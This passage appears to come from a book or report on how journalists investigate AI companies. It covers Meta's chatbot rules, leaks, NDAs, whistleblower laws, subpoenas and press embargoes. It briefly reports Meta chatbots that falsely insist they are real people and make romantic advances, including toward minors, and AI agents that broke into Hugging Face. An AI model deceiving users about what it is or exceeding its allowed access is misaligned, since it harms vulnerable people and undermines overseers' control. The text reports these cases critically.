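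Meta's objection to manufactured conversations is weak, because its own contractors manufactured them on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes one round of tests, finished in August 2025, in which contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts to rivals' chatbots without telling the rivals. Many of the prompts were written as if by a child in crisis. Meta defended the work as normal industry practice, which is fair, since a company can't responsibly wait for a real child in crisis to test its safeguards. With 45,000 trials, more than most newsrooms could afford, even a failure rate of 0.02% should produce about nine failures.

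Newsrooms could still publish their counts more often. Reuters spent several weeks testing chatbots that imitated celebrities on Meta's platforms. In the version of the story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reported that the chatbots "often" insisted they were the real people and "routinely" made sexual advances. With a count of the conversations, readers would have known how frequently each happened.

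### Reuters' stories about Meta's chatbots

The Journal's conversations showed how Meta's chatbots behaved, but not which behaviour Meta had approved. Horwitz, who had moved from the Journal to Reuters that summer, obtained Meta's rules for the chatbots. He said in an interview that he had worked on chatbots and children at both employers (Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). Reuters published two of his stories on 14 August 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces both in full. They belong to a series, partly about scam advertising on Meta's platforms, for which Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting.

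One story was about "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they trained the company's chatbots. It listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist among those who had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave sample dialogue. They prohibited some replies, such as those describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, and did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting.

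Horwitz told Hendrix that the label "acceptable" in Meta's document marked replies that trainers could leave alone, even if they were not ideal. The document is therefore better evidence of what Meta tolerated than of what it wanted.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so Reuters did not have to prove it, as reporters usually must. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on romance with children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and it declined to give Reuters the revised document. Its explanation that the passages were an error is hard to accept without more detail. One mistaken sentence could easily go unnoticed in a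 200-page document, but this rule came with worked examples and had the approval of several departments.

The other story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke in 2017 and was becoming confused. On Facebook Messenger he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta itself had created. His family gave Reuters the whole transcript of about a thousand words. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. A notice at the top warned that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen.

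On the evening of 25 March 2025, Bue set off for the train with a suitcase. He fell near a car park on a Rutgers University campus, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. The transcript is strong evidence of why he left home, but he could have fallen on any walk in the dark. Horwitz told Hendrix that there was "a lot of bad luck" in how Bue died.

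Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. The characters routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down, and they often suggested meeting in person. Big sis Billie named a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

The document and the conversations were more convincing together, because Meta could have blamed the conversations alone on a malfunction, or answered the document alone by saying that no chatbot behaved that way in practice. The reporter's chats also showed that Bue's experience was not unique and that Meta had not fixed the problem since. Together, the evidence shows that Meta's rules allowed what its chatbots were doing, but it does not prove that the rules caused the behaviour, because a model can learn to flirt from its training data.

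Bue was an adult, so his case is weak evidence about children. The evidence of how chatbots actually behaved with children came from the Journal's tests and from an account that Horwitz registered to a fictitious 14-year-old. Reuters described the account when it reported its own prize (Ax (2026), in *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*). According to Ax, the account showed the effect of Meta's decision to make its chatbots capable of romantic role play with minors. Neither August story gives the age on the reporter's test account or the number of chats, so readers can't work out a rate.

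### Meta's changes and the official inquiries

Reuters originally reported that Meta struck out the passages after receiving the news agency's questions, before any coverage appeared. But Ax later wrote that Meta revised its guidelines in response to the outcry over the coverage.

Meta announced further changes after publication. At the end of August, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors or discussing suicide and self-harm with them, and would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some characters (Reuters (2025)). In October, it said it would let parents turn off their children's private chats with AI characters (Associated Press (2025)). In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to The Decoder. Teenagers could still use its general AI assistant.

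Politicians and regulators acted quickly too:

- On 15 August, the day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the guidelines and records of who had changed them, when and why.
- The same day, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, PPC Land reported.
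- On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. Their letter cited both the Journal and Reuters, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*.
- In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. The announcement by the FTC (2025) describes a study with no specific law enforcement purpose and does not mention Reuters.

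Reuters clearly prompted Hawley's investigation, since his letter repeats its findings. Its influence on the commission is harder to judge, because other companies' chatbots were also under scrutiny by then. Hawley also demanded drafts and names, which could show who argued for the rules and who objected. The document Reuters reported on contained only the finished rules.

### Documents from lawsuits

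Some of that history came out in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. Through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, his office obtained employees' messages about the chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages that became public in January 2026.

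In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. That March, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use. One wrote that the safety side had pushed for parental controls but the AI division's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". These messages make it harder to believe that the guideline on children was simply an error, because employees were already working on a product that matched it.

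The messages are weaker evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He wrote none of those cited in the filing, so his views appear only through other people's accounts. In a February 2024 message, one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. Torrez argued that Zuckerberg had rejected reasonable safeguards. Stone accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents" and pointed to the February message. Reuters' headline reflects the state's side of this argument, although the article gives both sides.

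Reporters could hardly have gotten this evidence from interviews. Employees wrote the messages to colleagues at the time, without knowing how events would turn out, whereas someone interviewed two years later has had time to forget, or to make her own role look better. A company can decline an interview, but a court can punish it for withholding or destroying evidence. Lawyers can also demand documents from people outside the case.

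Most of what the parties exchange never becomes public, however. A document usually has to pass through several stages:

1. One side asks for it, and the other hands it over, often under an order that keeps it confidential.
2. A lawyer attaches it to a filing or shows it at trial.
3. If someone asks the judge to seal it, the judge weighs the reasons for secrecy against the public's right to see court records.

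Companies sometimes ask for more secrecy than they need. In January 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, rejected Meta's attempt to black out large parts of filings in a copyright suit by a group of authors. He wrote that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business secrets. The filings showed employees discussing the use of LibGen, a collection of pirated books, to train AI models.

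Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, which skews the record. They look only for evidence on the legal questions. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, was largely about whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so his lawyers had more reason to look for messages about money and control than for safety test results. Lawyers also pick the most damaging passages they can find. In copyright cases, a publisher's lawyers will quote the executive who sounds guilty and leave out the colleague who thought the practice was lawful.

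The private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers quoted entries from 2017 in which Brockman worried that it would be wrong to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. In January 2026, OpenAI replied that the lawyers had taken his words out of context, and published longer extracts. These showed more of what Brockman had been considering, though OpenAI had also chosen where they began and ended.

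A reporter can correct for some of this by reading both sides' exhibits, asking for the rest of an email thread, and checking whether the author explained the passage under oath. These steps won't uncover a document that neither side wanted to use.

### Tax and company filings

Other records are public even without a lawsuit. American nonprofits must file an annual tax return, Form 990, that lists their income, directors, grants and highest-paid staff. The form's questions are the same each year, so reporters can compare returns to find changes. In its return for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its return for 2024 left out "safely". The omission may reflect a change in priorities, or it may only have made the form match OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also stated the mission without that word.

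With the usual extension, a nonprofit can file its return for a calendar year in November of the following year, so a payment made in January may go undisclosed for 22 months. These returns also contain little about for-profit subsidiaries, where AI companies do most of their business.

Reporters can sometimes learn about a private company from the accounts of a public company that owns part of it. Microsoft disclosed that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Microsoft's accounts include OpenAI's losses in proportion to its stake. If the stake was 27%, OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter (3.1 ÷ 0.27). If it was 32.5%, the figure Microsoft gave for its holding before recent funding rounds, the loss was about $9.5 billion. Taxes and accounting adjustments add uncertainty. A careful reporter would write that the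 filing implied a loss of roughly $10 billion or more, and would show the calculation.

### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, Tyler Johnston's Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a large collection of material on OpenAI's governance, its safety culture and the conduct of its leaders, especially Sam Altman. The collection draws on legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Much of this material had already appeared elsewhere, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

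Such a collection saves reporters weeks of searching and helps them notice when a complaint from 2020 resembles one from 2023. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single incident may appear in a book, a magazine article by the book's author, and several news stories about both.

The compilers also wanted OpenAI to reform its governance, so they had little reason to look for occasions when its leaders behaved well. This doesn't make the documents they collected less genuine, and readers can follow the references. A reporter should follow them too and cite the original complaint or letter, because if the original is wrong, every later account that relied on it is also wrong.

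## Contracts, laws and legal threats that limit who can speak

Tyler Johnston could compile the OpenAI Files largely from material that other people had already made public. For anything newer, reporters usually need a source inside the company, and almost everyone there has signed a confidentiality agreement. Most of the legal pressure falls on these sources, because in the United States a newsroom can generally publish a leaked document without penalty, while the employee who leaked it can be fired and sued.

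### What contracts can and cannot forbid

New employees at AI companies normally sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start work. These agreements tend to define confidential information broadly enough to include research plans and meeting minutes. An employee can still say publicly that the company is reckless, but she can't support the claim with anything she learned in confidence, so the company can dismiss it as one person's opinion.

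A non-disparagement agreement, which companies usually ask for when an employee leaves, would stop a former employee from calling the company reckless at all. If a company thinks someone has broken either kind of agreement, it can sue for damages or seek a court order to make them stop. It seldom has to, because few people will risk a lawsuit against an employer with billions of dollars.

Trade-secret law also applies to people who have signed nothing. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A training method easily qualifies, but an executive's lie to the board generally doesn't, because a competitor couldn't make money from it. Companies have a reason to pursue even harmless leaks, because a company that ignores them may later struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable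 steps to protect its secrets.

Several American laws override these contracts:

- An employer can't stop someone from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities. A rule of the SEC, the securities regulator, specifically bans agreements that get in the way of reports to the commission.
- Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.
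- In California, a severance agreement can't stop a former employee from discussing harassment, discrimination or other unlawful conduct at work.
- Federal labour law protects most employees below management who act together over pay or conditions, including when they talk to the press.

Only the two workplace rules give much protection to someone who talks to a reporter. For example, a safety researcher might learn that her company cut short its tests of a model to meet a launch date. That may be legal, and it has little to do with her own working conditions, so none of these laws clearly protects her if she gives a reporter the test schedule.

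Companies can also write contracts that restrict employees more than the law allows, and employees may obey them anyway. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's earlier agreements. They said the agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing certain information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

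### Agreements at Anthropic and Meta

A few weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism by former staff, a participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He cited private information that he couldn't share, and said he knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity.

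Several current and former employees answered that they were under no such agreement. Their replies were weak evidence about everyone else, because people who have signed one must keep quiet about it. Readers therefore hear only denials, even if others have signed.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed part of the claim. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had begun removing the terms in June 2024, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. This helps former safety researchers a good deal, but is less help to someone who wants to criticise the company's politics or its treatment of staff.

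Meta has enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta called its accusations false. Within days, an arbitrator acting under her 2017 severance agreement ordered her to stop promoting the book, which kept her from discussing it in interviews. The order did not bind her publisher, which had not signed the agreement and continued to sell the book. It became a bestseller.

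Money can discourage criticism even without a contract. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in court papers that Altman had lied to staff. He told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity. He stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Markov spoke anyway, but many of his former colleagues also hold OpenAI shares.

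### Leak investigations and dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its long-term safety team, for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* He later said he had removed sensitive details from a safety document and shared it with three outside researchers for comment.

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

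OpenAI said three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The article also collects their earlier posts on X, including one from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

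The reasons that the three say they heard don't match one another. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected their accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.
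- Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak's posts partly fit that claim, since OpenAI had tolerated his public opinions. Non-disclosure agreements also distinguish between opinions and information. But a company that wanted to remove its critics could wait for them to break a rule about information, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without knowing what the three shared.

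Later reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The setting proves little, because careful people use it for innocent conversations and it deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers. All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company or leaking concerns about a new model to the technology publication The Information.

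In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". The claim is easy to believe, although they have an interest in making it. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over messages to a safety researcher will probably hesitate to message a reporter.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared and with whom. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. They learned of the warnings from the newspaper, whose source was presumably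 not supposed to discuss them.

### Why companies enforce secrecy

Some leaks are theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computers to benefit China. A company that discovers missing files can't know at first whether a spy or a whistleblower took them.

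Secrecy also has some benefits for safety. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake in a meeting if they don't expect to read about it the next day. Companies give evaluators such as METR access to unreleased work because they trust the evaluators to keep it private, and a leak could make the next company refuse. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote after the dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and that the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He stressed that this did not make the dismissals right. If the law did protect such disclosures, an employee could choose which group to trust with a company's designs, and some groups have close ties to competitors.

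These arguments are strong for information that would help someone build or steal a model. They are much weaker for a warning that a company ignored, which a reporter can describe without technical details. They are weakest for an agreement when the people who sign it can't reveal that it exists. An employer may reasonably pay a fired employee not to complain about the firing, but it could still let him disclose that he accepted the payment.

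### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind asked AI companies for more freedom to speak. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not illegal.

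They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who took risk-related confidential information to the public after those channels failed, a protection no American whistleblower law gives them.

Platformer warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations, and complained that such letters rarely explain what developing AI safely would involve. The only specific complaint a signer gave the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. As Platformer acknowledged, the signers' contracts may explain the lack of detail, but readers can't tell whether a signer knows something terrible and can't say it or has only a general worry.

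### Whistleblower laws in 2026

By late 2026, insiders had somewhat more protection than the signers did, but most of it applied only to reports to the authorities or an employer. The three main laws and proposals cover different people.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Explicitly covers the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |
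| Who | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks; other employees if they report a violation of the law | Anyone who learned of a violation through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees; contractors too in a June 2026 version |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of the AI Act | Violations, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public |
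| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | The employer or a public authority | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| Going to the press | Not explicitly protected | Protected under certain conditions | Not among the protected channels |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees for protected reports or signing contracts that prevent such reports. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) gives the text. An employee who sues needs to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send the reporter monthly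 updates, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses.

The law sets a high bar for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that many deaths in separate incidents might not count. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages. The law doesn't protect contractors, and an analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed them from an earlier draft.

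On the other hand, SB 53 lets employees challenge what their company publishes about itself. If a researcher has good reason to believe that her company's safety document misstates the result of a test of whether its AI helps with biological weapons, she can take the evidence to the attorney general, and the company cannot legally fire her for doing so. She loses that protection if she takes the same evidence to a reporter. She may also lose it if she reports a catastrophic risk to a member of Congress such as Casar, since LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes Congress.

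The EU's whistleblower directive allows people to go to the press in some circumstances. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, a person may go public if she has already reported a violation and nobody has acted properly within three months. She may do so at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would punish her or are colluding with the company. She may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to reveal the violation and serves the public interest. Member states have applied these rules differently, often allowing public disclosure only as a last resort.

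The European Commission's AI Office also has an encrypted reporting tool. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the directive requires a working relationship under EU law, so it won't help most employees in San Francisco. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

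Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, cites the chilling effect of severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies. The bill would let an employee who suffered retaliation get her job back and receive double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

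The federal bill's main advantage over SB 53 is that it can protect someone who reports a danger to fewer than 50 people. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support the bill for that reason but want it to go further. Koch founded an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule would probably not have covered her concerns, however well she could prove them. The federal bill might have, if she had taken them to her superiors and a court had found the danger specific enough.

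### Legal protection for reporters

A reporter hasn't signed the company's contracts. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in the recording. Newsrooms rely on that principle when they publish leaks, but it doesn't protect a reporter who helps a source break into a computer.

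AI companies and their executives can sue for defamation if a story is false and damages their reputation. In the United States, a public figure such as Altman must prove that the reporter knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Defending a story is harder in England, where reporters generally have to prove that a damaging statement is true or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. But a company suing there must first show that the story caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

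Reporters have further protection when they quote court papers. A fair and accurate report of Markov's declaration is much safer to publish than the same accusation from an interview, so lawsuits are valuable to newsrooms even when the documents contain nothing new.

A company can hurt a small publication with a lawsuit that it expects to lose, since the publication still has to pay lawyers. Critics call such cases SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation. California's anti-SLAPP law lets the defendant ask a judge to throw out a claim early. The plaintiff must then show enough evidence that it could win, and usually pays the defendant's legal costs if it can't. Most states have an anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on SLAPPs in cross-border civil cases, and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law.

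These laws apply only once somebody sues, so they do nothing when an editor cuts a paragraph because of a lawyer's letter. Neither readers nor researchers can count how often that happens.

Courts may also try to make reporters name their sources. Nearly every American state has a shield law or court rulings that limit this, and California's constitution protects journalists from contempt charges if they refuse. Congress has never passed a federal shield law. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that reporters could not refuse to answer a grand jury's questions. In April 2025, the Justice Department dropped a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak cases.

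Apple tested California's shield law in 2004, when it tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. It sought the emails of one site's publisher from his email provider. A state appeals court ruled against Apple in 2006. The court treated the websites' writers as journalists and noted that Apple had not questioned its own employees under oath before pursuing the writers. Rulings like this protect reporters but push companies to look for leakers among their staff, and a shield law doesn't protect a source if her employer finds the messages on her phone.

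### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Shield laws are less certain to help advocacy groups than reporters, even when the groups investigate companies and talk to the same insiders. NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. The groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI later criticised the story over its funding.

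OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Under federal rules, lawyers in a lawsuit can demand documents from someone outside the case without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyers must persuade a judge to enforce the demand. A large company can therefore send a subpoena at almost no cost, but the recipient needs a lawyer to answer it safely.

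Nathan Calvin of Encode received two subpoenas from OpenAI in August 2025, one for Encode and one for him personally, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought them as he and his wife sat down to dinner, in an account that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring.

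Johnston was then the only employee of The Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of 19 August, his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal documents. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which former employees, congressional offices and investors his group had spoken to, and what it had told them. OpenAI also demanded his communications with journalists. A reporter in California could probably have refused to hand over such messages, but a nonprofit's copies may not be protected. If one of those former employees had also been a newspaper's confidential source, OpenAI might have identified her without subpoenaing the newspaper.

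OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the demands. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors had funded or coordinated its critics. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on aligning it with other rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

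Kwon's explanation justifies some of what OpenAI asked for. Encode had filed a brief in the case, and a company may reasonably ask who funds a group that opposes it in court. But OpenAI could have found that out with a short request for records of any money from Musk. It is hard to see why it needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or Johnston's emails to reporters. Johnston also pointed out that his group had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

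By Calvin's account, he objected, handed over nothing and heard no more about it. He also kept quiet until the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Johnston said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news about the subpoena. He suggested that making a critic uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation, though he offered no evidence that OpenAI had intended this. Johnston himself was not silenced, and his exposé of Acutus appeared the following year.

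### Reporting on Chinese AI companies

Reporters in the United States mostly worry about what will happen to their sources, but in China the state also controls who may publish. News organisations need a licence, propaganda officials can order them to drop a story, and private websites may not do their own reporting on politics or current affairs. Business publications such as Caixin and LatePost have more freedom and break news about technology companies, but they can lose that freedom if a company becomes a source of national pride, as DeepSeek did in early 2025.

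Foreign newsrooms can publish what they like abroad, but they have trouble gathering information in China. Their correspondents need government accreditation, and Chinese citizens may work for them only as assistants, not as reporters. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase the law leaves vague. An engineer in Hangzhou who leaked a safety test could face a criminal investigation, while one in California would face dismissal.

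Reporters therefore depend more on sources outside the companies, who have their own interests. In June 2025 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to evade US limits on chip exports. Its main source was an anonymous senior US official. The official may have been right, but the US government was competing with China over AI, and no former DeepSeek employees confirmed the story on the record.

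Technical evidence is often easier to get from Chinese AI companies than from American ones. DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors let anyone download their models, so a reporter can test them on her own computer without the company's knowledge. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. Testing a model or finding an exposed database doesn't show whether anyone inside the company had objected to a release or warned about the database.

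Because of these limits, readers can't compare the companies by counting scandals. The Western press has reported many more scandals at OpenAI than at DeepSeek, but OpenAI's former employees can sue, testify and give interviews. If DeepSeek had used an exit agreement like OpenAI's, a foreign reporter would have had little chance of seeing it.

Chinese insiders sometimes manage to speak. In July 2025 an anonymous group posted an analysis on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, claiming that a Huawei model closely resembled one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying it. Someone who claimed to work on Huawei's models then posted a long account on the same site, accusing colleagues of passing off competitors' models as their own. China's censors can't easily remove a single page from GitHub, and blocking the whole site would hurt Chinese programmers. But reporters couldn't establish who had written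 the account, so they could report only the accusation and Huawei's earlier denial.

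## How companies grant and withhold access

The contracts that keep employees from talking to reporters also let a company decide when employees may talk. An AI company can offer a reporter an early copy of a model or a research paper, an interview with its chief executive, or a visit to its offices. In exchange, the company gets attention when it wants it, and often a story about the subject it wanted to discuss. The two sides rarely write this bargain down. A reporter owes the company nothing for an interview, but she knows the company can give the next one to another reporter.

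Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024) is a small example of a company granting access. OpenAI told Axios about the appointment before anyone else, which gave Axios an exclusive and OpenAI news coverage of a staff promotion. A job advertisement copied on refresh.cv, apparently for OpenAI's communications team, is for someone who can "influence coverage" by supplying publications with useful facts and experts to interview. Press officers at most large companies do similar work.

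### An embargoed launch, step by step

An embargo binds a reporter only if she has agreed to it. It is seldom a formal contract, and a company usually punishes a breach by leaving the reporter out of later launches. A model launch typically goes like this:

1. The company chooses a date and a few newsrooms. A press officer asks each reporter to accept the embargo before revealing the news.
2. Some hours or days before the launch, the reporter receives a draft announcement and a table of test scores. She may also get a call with an executive and a chance to try the model. The system card may not be ready until launch day.
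3. She sends the company questions and looks for outside experts. Most of them haven't used the model, so they can comment only on the company's own figures.
4. At the agreed minute, she and her competitors publish, along with the company.
5. Researchers and customers start testing the model. Their results appear over the following days or weeks, when fewer people are paying attention.

Suppose a reporter gets a model and its 200-page system card two working days early, or about sixteen hours. Reading the card at two minutes a page takes nearly seven hours. To estimate the rate of harmful replies to within about five percentage points, whatever the true rate, she needs nearly 400 trials, which take more than six hours at a minute each. That leaves less than three hours to interview anyone, write the story and get it edited. She will probably skip the trials and attribute the card's scores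 to the company. If she waits and tests the model properly, her competitors will publish first and her editor may no longer want the story.

Some early users get longer access. The blogger Simon Willison had two weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Two weeks is long enough to form a view of a model, but OpenAI still chose who got early access.

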